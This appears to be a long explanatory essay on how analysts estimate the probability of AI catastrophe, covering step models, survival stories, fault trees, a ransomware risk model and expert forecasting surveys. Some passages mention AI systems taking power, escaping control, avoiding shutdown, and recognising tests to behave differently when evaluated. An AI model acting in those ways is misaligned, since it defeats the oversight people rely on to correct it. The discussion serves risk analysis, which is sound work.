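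In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims do require many things to go right. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, each part should be considered separately. Putting a complicated claim into one or two steps can hide how much it requires. If a hidden factor links the steps, Carlsmith would make that factor a separate step. In Silver's case, that would mean first estimating the chance that Trump was a very effective campaigner, then his chance of winning the nomination if he was and if he wasn't.

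Carlsmith also doubted that he had missed many other routes. Almost any story in which AI takes power includes enormous damage and the loss of human control, so those premises exclude very few scenarios. But he accepted some of the criticism and was considering a higher estimate for takeover, because he thought he had underestimated how likely AI is to take power once it has done a trillion dollars of damage.

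The length of the chain can explain only part of the gap between 5% and 69%. Replacing just two of Carlsmith's figures with Soares's (alignment from 40% to 90%, takeover from 40% to 95%) raises the product to 27%. These figures differ because Soares expects developers to release systems with obvious faults, and thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone. Carlsmith expects years of useful experience with weaker systems, and a fierce public reaction if one of them kills millions.

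Calling the method itself a fallacy goes too far. Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman, who discusses the charge in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted to see more cases of the method failing before anyone named a fallacy after it. That seems fair, since one bad election forecast doesn't show how often step models go wrong. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used such breakdowns all the time.

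People may also make the opposite mistake. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) claims that they fail to multiply the probabilities of independent events at all. Ten independent steps that each have a 90% chance of success have only a 35% chance of all succeeding, but someone who looks at the steps one by one could easily expect much better odds.

As a check, an analyst can imagine each condition in detail before estimating the next step. Before estimating the probability of takeover in Carlsmith's model, for example, the analyst could write a page about the world in which AI has just done a trillion dollars of damage, explaining who released it, why the tests missed the problem, and what governments had already tried. If the estimate is the same as it would have been without the exercise, the analyst has probably not taken the condition seriously.

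### Counting the ways to survive

Soares suggested breaking survival into requirements too, as another check. Someone might think humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of having all three is only 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without one of them, so this chain misses routes to survival just as his own misses routes to disaster.

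Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, avoid requiring everything to go right. They list four survival stories, described reasons why AI would not destroy humanity, and any one of them is enough:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
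- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each story faces a difficulty. The large amount of money and talent going into AI makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would have to hold around the world for thousands of years even though every country would gain by breaking it. AI systems may compete with people for resources and resist attempts to control them. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, but there are limits to how reliable people can make it.

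Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The method therefore multiplies the chance that there is no technical plateau by the chance that there is no ban given that there is no technical plateau, and so on. It works like four weighted coins that humanity tosses in turn, stopping as soon as one lands heads. The paper gives the results for several imaginary people:

| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
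|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Each percentage under a story is the chance that it succeeds if the stories to its left have failed. For the alignment fan, the chances of failure are 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, which multiply to a 21.6% chance of destruction. The pessimist's chance of failure for each story is nine times the strong optimist's, so over four stories the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high. For someone who gives every story a 5% to 25% chance of success, the chance of destruction is between 32% and 81%. The paper mistakenly gives the lower end as 24%, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.

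Cappelen and his co-authors conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, for example at least 5%. They note that even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight to get below 5%, since 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. That much confidence may be reasonable, though. The difficulties they describe are reasons to doubt the survival stories, but none of them gives a probability.

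Soares's objection to Carlsmith also applies to this method. Anyone who wanted a lower figure could list more layers, just as a sceptic can add steps to a disaster scenario. Four layers at 50% give 6.25%, and a fifth at 50% would halve that to about 3.1%.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years and define destruction broadly. Their definition includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI systems merely hold political power. In a footnote, they tell readers who care more about catastrophes that kill millions to replace "P(doom)" with "P(gloom)". The reasoning also applies to the onset of a catastrophe, but the figures may not. For example, if a hostile AI killed 50 million people before humans disabled it, oversight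 would have saved humanity but not prevented the catastrophe.

### Do the two methods bracket the answer?

In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung compares survival stories with the usual method of describing routes to disaster. An estimate based on survival stories is too high if it misses a way to survive, so Dung treats it as an upper bound on the chance of destruction. He treats the usual method's estimate as a lower bound, because it is too low if it leaves out a way to be destroyed. He recommends using both methods.

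Dung's example of a neglected survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile to human goals and beyond human control. None takes over because the others would stop it, much as no single person has so far been able to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues count such cases as oversight, but they define oversight as people detecting and disabling dangerous systems, and here people may do neither. If this balance of power had, to use an invented figure, a 20% chance of saving humanity after the other four stories failed, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

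Adding an entry for "all other survival stories" would make the list logically complete, but Dung doesn't think it would solve the problem, because that entry is as hard to estimate as the catch-all in a list of disasters. Defining oversight broadly enough to include a balance of power among AI systems doesn't help either, because an analyst who never thought of that possibility will still have left it out of the estimate for oversight.

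Dung's reasoning is sound for one person with consistent beliefs, as long as both methods use the same outcome and time horizon. Every listed disaster ends in destruction, and destruction requires every listed survival story to fail, so

P(at least one listed disaster happens) ≤ P(destruction) ≤ P(every listed survival story fails)

This limits what the person can consistently believe, but it doesn't guarantee that the true risk, or a well-informed estimate of it, lies between the two figures. If Carlsmith's 40% for alignment should have been 20%, his product would be 2.6%, and his 5% would be too high to serve as a lower bound. Errors like this can go in either direction, unlike the error from leaving out a story.

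The supposed bounds from published figures can contradict each other. Soares's six estimates give a lower bound of 69%, while the strong optimist's give an upper bound of 0.01%. Carlsmith's 5.1% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% are close only by coincidence, so they don't fix the answer to within about a percentage point. Carlsmith was estimating the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. The moderate optimist's figure covers thousands of years and includes misuse by terrorists, and its 50% inputs are only illustrative.

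Dung suggests testing estimates for conflicts. If an analyst's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of the two must be wrong. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because both can rest on the same mistake. For example, someone who wrongly believes that alignment is easy will use that belief in both calculations and get two low figures that don't conflict.

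### From single figures to distributions

Carlsmith multiplied together a single estimate for each step, even though he was very unsure of these estimates. In 2022 a health economist writing under the pseudonym Froolow replaced each one with a spread of opinions and reported a risk of only 1.6%.

Froolow surveyed 42 people from online forums where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They answered questions based on Carlsmith's premises, without the 2070 deadline. Froolow assumed that the AI would exist and separated a loss of control from disasters that people cause with AI on purpose, so the results are more comparable to Carlsmith's 8% than to his 5%.

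A computer then generated 5,000 artificial estimates. For each one, it picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the answers together. Froolow took this method from a study by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has found no sign of other civilizations in space.

Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, but slightly more than half of the artificial estimates were below 3%. This is because a single low answer makes the product low, however high the other answers are. For example, five answers of 90% and one of 5% give 3%, and raising the five to 100% would increase the product only to 5%. About one artificial estimate in 20 was 50% or more.

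The 1.6% comes from the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, you turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply all 5,000 odds together, take the 5,000th root and turn the result back into a probability. This gives a typical value that a few high estimates don't affect much. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 estimates was about 9.6%, six times as high.

The survey doesn't establish Froolow's conclusion that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. It shows how much people's opinions differ. Half of the combinations of those opinions give a risk below 3%, but that doesn't mean there is an even chance that the danger is small.

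### Which average a decision needs

An example with two steps shows how the two averages differ. Suppose disaster requires both steps and the analyst gives each a 50% chance, so the product is 25%. Now suppose the analyst is less sure, and thinks each figure is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, independently of the other. The four possible products are 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%. The median, or middle value, falls to 16%, but the arithmetic mean is still 25%.

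*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the same pattern in a computer version of Carlsmith's model. As its builders added more uncertainty to his six figures, the median fell from 5% to about 0.75% while the mean hardly moved. They explain this with an identity for two uncertain figures x and y:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E is the arithmetic mean, and cov is the covariance, which measures whether x and y tend to be high together. If x and y are independent, the covariance is zero, so the mean of the product equals the product of the means, however uncertain each figure is.

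The fall in the median doesn't mean the world is safer, because the same uncertainty raises the median when the steps lead to survival instead of disaster. Suppose humanity survives only if two safeguards both work, and each has a 50% chance of working, so the chance of disaster is 75%. With the same uncertainty as before, the chance of survival is 4%, 16%, 16% or 64%, and the chance of disaster is 96%, 84%, 84% or 36%. The median chance of disaster rises to 84%, while the mean is still 75%.

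The arithmetic mean is the right average for deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Out of 1,000 futures, 500 have the lower risk, and 5 of those end in disaster. The other 500 have the higher risk, and 245 of those end in disaster. That makes 250 disasters, or 25%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. A government that used it to value a safeguard that halves the risk would expect to prevent 45 disasters instead of 125.

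For some questions the mean is misleading. If our galaxy is equally likely to contain no other civilizations or a million, the mean is half a million, but there is still a 50% chance that we are alone. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted to estimate the chance that we are alone, so they needed the share of possibilities with no other civilizations. The chance of an AI catastrophe is already a probability, so averaging over its possible values gives the answer directly.

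Froolow defended the geometric mean as a common way to pool several people's forecasts. There is a reasonable case for that use, but most of the 5,000 estimates were not anyone's actual forecasts. When Froolow multiplied each respondent's own answers, the geometric mean of the odds was 2.3% and the arithmetic mean was 17.3%. The arithmetic mean is higher than the earlier 9.6%, probably in large part because people who give a high answer at one step tend to give high answers at others, and random mixing removes that correlation.

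Froolow's wider advice to look at the whole distribution, and not only its average, still holds. In the invented case of a risk that is either 1% or 49%, a study that could establish which is correct might be very useful, because a government would act very differently in each case. Someone who saw only the 25% average would not know that.

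## Estimating onset from tests, incidents and risk models

Carlsmith's probabilities and those of Froolow's respondents were judgements. For some scenarios, an analyst can base part of the estimate on evidence, such as tests of what AI systems can do and records of past attacks. This evidence alone doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. A test may show that an AI system can write malicious software, but not how many criminals will use it, whether their targets will stop them, or how much damage they will do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats test scores as inputs to a risk model, which describes the steps from a danger to a harm and is used to estimate how likely and severe the harm is.

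Other industries have built risk models for decades, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that their use for the most advanced AI has so far been limited.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe in a nuclear reactor, and branches forward wherever a safeguard might work or fail. Scenario B of the invented example, catastrophic human misuse of AI, can show how this works. Suppose that engineered pandemics are the only misuse that matters, and imagine 1,000 futures, again with invented figures:

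- In 400 futures, a group tries to make a pandemic pathogen with the help of an AI system.
- The system's safeguards fail in 200 of these, and the group releases a pathogen in 80 of the 200.
- The safeguards hold in the other 200, but in 20 of them the group finds a less protected AI system and releases a pathogen anyway.
- Of the 100 futures with a release, health authorities contain the outbreak in 20, and the other 80 end in catastrophe.

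That gives the 8% onset probability for scenario B. If containment is equally likely on both branches, a step model that requires the safeguards to fail would give only 6.4%, because it leaves out the groups that switch to another system. An event tree makes this mistake less likely because the analyst has to consider what happens next even when a safeguard works.

A fault tree starts from the failure and works backward to its causes, which are connected by gates. An AND gate means that all of the causes must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. Suppose the safeguards above fail if the group either steals the AI system and strips out its protections, or tricks the system into helping and the company's monitoring misses this. The first has a 20% chance. The chance of tricking the system is 75%, and monitoring misses half of those cases.

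AND gate: 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375

OR gate: 0.20 + 0.375 − (0.20 × 0.375) = 0.50

This is the 50% chance of failure in the event tree. The subtraction avoids double counting cases where the group does both, and it assumes the two routes are independent.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop of 22 experts, identifies the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of both techniques. The study divided a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events and combined their probabilities. Engineers could do this because they had designed the reactor's parts and could list most of the ways each could fail. Nobody has a comparable list for a large language model, which works in open-ended settings and can make errors that don't show in its output.

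### A model of AI-assisted ransomware

SaferAI, an AI risk research organisation, has developed one of the most detailed methods for quantifying AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

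The researchers first chose scenarios. Combining lists of attackers, targets and types of attack can produce hundreds of possibilities, so they dropped unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past and in which they expected AI to help. Nine scenarios remained, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Common attacks provide data, but favouring them makes the method less likely to cover unprecedented events such as an AI catastrophe.

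In one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware gang of about ten people breaks into the network of a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands money. The next step is to estimate a baseline, which is the damage such gangs would do without useful help from AI.

| Input to the baseline | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs that make this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
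| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of breaking into the network | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Chance of gaining administrator powers | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Chance of finding the important systems and data | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Chance of collecting the data | 90% | 75% to 95% |
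| Chance of staying in contact with the malicious code | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Chance of sending the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% |
| Chance of encrypting the files | 80% | 60% to 90% |
| Average ransom, counting firms that refuse to pay | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds if the attack has got that far. The nine percentages multiply to 6.4%, and the two costs add up to about $0.8 million, so the baseline is

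10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The evidence for these inputs is uneven. The figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between three calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400. One is based on past cases, which suggest three or four successful attacks per gang member per year, or 30 to 40 per gang, but the finished baseline implies only about 13 per gang. As a rough check, if all ransomware criminals earned as much as these gangs, ransom payments would total about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis estimated for 2024. But this check doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up about four fifths of the damage in the model.

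To add AI, Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They pick five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they ask experts what value an input would take if criminals had an AI system that could solve tasks up to that difficulty but no harder. Some of the links between benchmarks and inputs are reasonable, since an AI that can exploit real vulnerabilities would probably help a gang break into a network. Others are weak, such as the link between Cybench and the outcome of ransom negotiations. The researchers chose Cybench because its cryptography puzzles may indicate how well a gang can encrypt files, but they concede that neither benchmark is ideal for this.

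Nine security specialists gave estimates for the ransomware scenario, which required 50 from each of them, covering ten inputs at five levels of difficulty. Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have been impractical, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different experts and used only its estimates for the other eight. On ransomware, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the specialists' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The specialists expected AI to increase total damage far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

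The last step is a simulation of 100,000 trials. In each trial, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from the range that expert thought plausible, and multiplies them. Unlike Froolow's random mixing, this preserves any tendency of an expert to give high or low answers throughout. The simulated experts' estimates produced these results:

| AI available to the gangs | Yearly damage, 5th percentile | Most common value | 95th percentile |
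|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that can solve all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million and the baseline of $102 million are not comparable, so their closeness doesn't show that the AI of 2025 made no difference. The baseline is the product of the most likely values of the inputs, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. The two methods can give very different results for the same quantity. With the AI of October 2025, the chance that an attack succeeds is about 11% if the most likely values for the nine steps are multiplied, but the most common result in the simulation is only 1.6%. When Murray and colleagues compared simulated averages with and without AI, they found that AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, including this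 one.

In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, the expected damage fell. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The researchers found that the method also contributed, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some very high values and so lowered the average. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

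None of these results is a probability of onset. The range in the table describes uncertainty about average yearly damage, so its upper end means there is a 5% chance that this average exceeds $1.75 billion, not a 5% chance of a single attack that costly. To estimate onset, an analyst needs the chance that one event exceeds the catastrophe threshold, which depends on rare extremes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find these extremes hard to judge and suggest modelling them separately. They also advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet.

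### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

The ransomware model is a simple Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain facts depend on which others. Each fact has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the facts that point to it. When new evidence arrives, an analyst can use the network to update all the probabilities.

As an example with invented figures, suppose there is a 30% chance that a new AI system can write malicious code that antivirus software misses. A system with this ability passes a certain test 90% of the time, while a system without it passes 20% of the time, perhaps because it has memorised the answers. Out of 1,000 systems, 270 of the 300 with the ability would pass, and so would 140 of the 700 without it. A pass therefore raises the chance that the system has the ability to 270 out of 410, or 66%. If an attack succeeds 40%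 of the time with the ability and 10% of the time without it, the pass raises the attack's chance of success from 19% to about 30%. The same ability might also help at other steps of an attack, and an analyst can link the ability to those steps in the risk model so that one test result updates the estimates for all of them.

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method, which follows individual attacks step by step, with an earlier proposal by Jackson, Raman and others for a broader network. The network represents the capabilities of AI, the attackers and the defences in one structure. It is meant to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold of harm. A government or company could commit in advance to an audit or a pause in deployment if that probability is high enough.

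Including the defences is an improvement. SaferAI's cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't respond with better protection, and both assumptions raise the estimates.

However, the arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders adapting to each other. The tables also grow quickly. A yes-or-no fact that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. With so little data on AI-enabled attacks, most of these numbers would have to come from experts.

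### Bands instead of exact figures

When the inputs are this uncertain, an exact percentage can make an estimate look better informed than it is. In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment published a nuclear-style risk assessment method for AI that uses broad bands of likelihood. Murray and colleagues write that the bands span orders of magnitude, and that the method combines them with severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to place each risk on a ten-level scale.

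Wisakanto's framework also includes a way to search for dangers. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do) and the parts of society it could affect. They consider what could go wrong because the system is good or bad at something. They then trace how it could lead to harm, working both forward from the system and backward from the harm, and record their assumptions. This should uncover scenarios that a list of familiar attacks would miss, though Murray and colleagues warn that it could produce an overwhelming number of them.

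For likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest this formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Bands make small errors harmless, but they don't protect against several large errors in the same direction. Suppose the three probabilities are 50%, 1% and 10%. Their product is 1 in 2,000, which would fall in a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the first probability were really 30%, the product would be about 1 in 3,300, still in that band. But if all three were three times too high, the correct product would be 1 in 54,000, which is in a lower band.

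### Why loss of control is harder to model

All these methods need analysts to identify how things could go wrong, and they work much better with some data. For cybercrime, security specialists have a shared catalogue of attack steps, MITRE ATT&CK, and years of incident data from before criminals had useful AI. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent catalogue exists for biological weapons or loss of control.

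For biological weapons, even the absence of recent attacks is evidence of how likely they are. If a certain kind of attack had a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of 30 years without one would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty years without an attack would therefore be good evidence that the yearly chance had been lower than 10%. AI could change that chance, but the analyst at least has a starting point to adjust.

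Loss of control has no such baseline, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, because it cannot happen without AI. Years in which no AI was capable of escaping control are not evidence of what a capable one would do. Entirely new kinds of misuse raise a similar problem. If amateur hackers have never attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, the baseline is zero attempts, and multiplying zero by any increase due to AI still gives zero. Someone has to choose a number of attempts above zero with almost no evidence.

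Tests can still help with some of the steps. In the invented step model for scenario A, AI capable of escaping control had a 50% chance of trying to, and researchers can observe how existing systems behave when given the opportunity. But experts at the 2026 workshop worried that AI systems may recognise when they are being tested, and a system that recognises a test might behave differently outside it. The 25% chance that an attempt grows into a catastrophe is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how people and institutions would respond to something they have never faced. For scenario A, these methods can organise the analyst's judgements, but they cannot replace most of them with data.

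### Coverage and validation

Even for misuse, a set of detailed models covers only part of the danger. Jackson and colleagues report a concern that many existing methods therefore produce something like a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention, but it cannot show that an AI system is safe. Nobody has an objective test of how many scenarios are enough. As with Dung's estimate, the result would not be a lower bound if the inputs were too high, and SaferAI's assumptions about attackers and defenders could make them too high.

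Adding detail to each scenario doesn't necessarily help. Smaller steps are easier to match with a test, but experts may imagine different versions of the same attack, and their combined answers may then describe an attack that couldn't happen. Workshop participants doubted that the available data justify very complex models.

The participants also saw validation as one of the least developed parts of the field, partly because there are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against. Cyberattacks leave records, but damage estimates vary widely between sources, and the records seldom show whether the attackers used AI. As more criminals use AI, researchers will also find it harder to establish what attacks would look like without it.

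Expert review provides a partial check on these estimates. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is some evidence that experts can spot wrong baseline figures, though only one expert took part. It doesn't show that they could spot a wrong figure for an event that has never happened.

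Analysts can also vary an input and see how much the result changes. If a large change makes little difference, an error in that input matters less. Several teams could model the same danger in different ways and, even if their total risk estimates differed, might agree on which safeguard would reduce the risk most. That agreement would help a government choose between safeguards, unless the models shared a mistaken assumption. Using AI to simulate the experts creates a particular risk of shared mistakes, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose dangers they are meant to measure.

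The most direct way to check a risk model is to test one part at a time. Researchers can give some novice hackers access to an AI system, give others none, and compare how many in each group complete a task. If the risk model predicts that AI doubles their chance of breaking into a network and the trial finds no difference, the analyst should revise that step. Such trials could improve the estimates for several steps in a misuse scenario, but no one can run one for the step in which an attack becomes a global catastrophe.

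## Asking experts and forecasters

Analysts have to rely on people's judgement for the steps that no trial can measure. Elicitation means obtaining probabilities from people through a structured procedure. The simplest procedure is a questionnaire. In more elaborate ones, participants explain their answers, argue with each other and answer again, sometimes for money.

People can still disagree widely when their estimates are collected carefully. In 2022 a group of unusually accurate forecasters put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 at 0.38%, while a group of AI experts put it at 3%. Both groups answered the same question, with the same definition and deadline, so the gap must reflect real disagreement.

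### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Both figures come from a tournament run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, as Bridget Williams notes in a summary for the institute. Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly made very accurate predictions, mostly about political and economic events less than two years away. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or threats to humanity in general.

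Experts and superforecasters first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams within their own group, and later mixed teams, so that each group had to deal with the other's arguments. In the fourth stage, each team read another team's reasons.

Accurate forecasts about the next two years are easy to reward, but a correct forecast of human extinction can't be rewarded after the event. For dates after 2030, the organizers therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they scored well if that second prediction was accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had recommended measures of this kind for questions that can't be scored against a known answer. The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for understanding other participants,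 who could all be wrong about AI. The organizers also gave prizes for good written reasons.

In the tournament, a catastrophe was an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a world population below 5,000. That threshold is slightly broader than literal extinction, but it leaves out other permanent outcomes. If billions of people lived under the permanent control of AI, that would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction, so scenario C of the invented example would add nothing to these forecasts.

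Counting all causes, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians for AI alone:

| Event caused by AI | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI experts |
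|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe, which is relevant to estimating the chance of recovery. The medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all causes.

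The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. This suggests some of the disagreement comes from people's general outlook on danger, since knowing a lot about AI is no reason to expect a nuclear war.

The teams' written reasons help explain the low figures for extinction. Several teams argued that killing almost everyone would be extremely hard. One pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and others doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down isolated tribes that posed no threat to it. More worried participants replied that an AI might kill people as a side effect, for example by lowering oxygen levels in the air to stop metal from corroding. The argument about remote tribes is a good reason to doubt that the population would fall below 5,000,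 but a much weaker reason to doubt that a tenth of humanity would die. It has no bearing on whether the survivors would keep control of their future.

Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and had little fear of an embarrassing result. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first finding has another possible explanation, since someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive in 2060 would also make unremarkable forecasts for 2024.

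The tournament's format may have been partly to blame. *The Extinction Tournament*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought 59 questions were too many for a proper argument about the few that mattered most. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look at it closely. Another participant recalled often waiting more than a week for teammates to reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

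### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute repeated the exercise with fewer people and only one subject, the danger from AI. It recruited 11 sceptics, mainly superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned, all experts. The sceptics gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the concerned group gave 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The organizers chose these people because they disagreed, so the figures don't represent the views of forecasters or experts in general.

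This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Neither side moved much towards the other. A lack of effort is unlikely to explain this, since the sceptics spent about 80 hours each on the project and the concerned participants about 31. The article version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), therefore presents the project as a test of the method's limits.

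The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Their forecasts implied that the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the 20-point gap between the sides by only about one percentage point.

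The two sides were much closer on a question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes cover more than existential catastrophe, which probably explains some of the agreement. But the sceptics weren't confident that AI would turn out well. Much of their optimism about 2100 came from the belief that changes on this scale take a long time.

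The institute concluded that the disagreement was mostly about the long run and about how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that change is gradual and to want strong evidence for something as unusual as human extinction. The concerned participants thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous enough to put the burden of proof on the optimists. Results due by 2030 could not easily settle this disagreement, which helps to explain why the best questions did so little to narrow it.

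### The AI Impacts surveys

Experts on AI risk are a small group, and many of them entered the field because they were worried. AI Impacts, a research project, has instead surveyed people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. It received 352 responses in 2016 (about 21% of the people it contacted), 738 in 2022 (about 17%) and 2,778 in 2023 (about 15%).

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave each participant one of three questions about extinction:

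| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The first question covers future AI advances in general, including AI that people cannot control, so the second event cannot be more likely than the first. Yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts had found the same two medians in 2022, so the difference is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. Perhaps a specific failure is easier to imagine than "future AI advances". The medians also exaggerate the difference, because people favor round numbers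 and few answer 7%. The second question's mean was only about three points higher.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of participants gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most participants (68%) thought good outcomes from AI that could outperform people at every task were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

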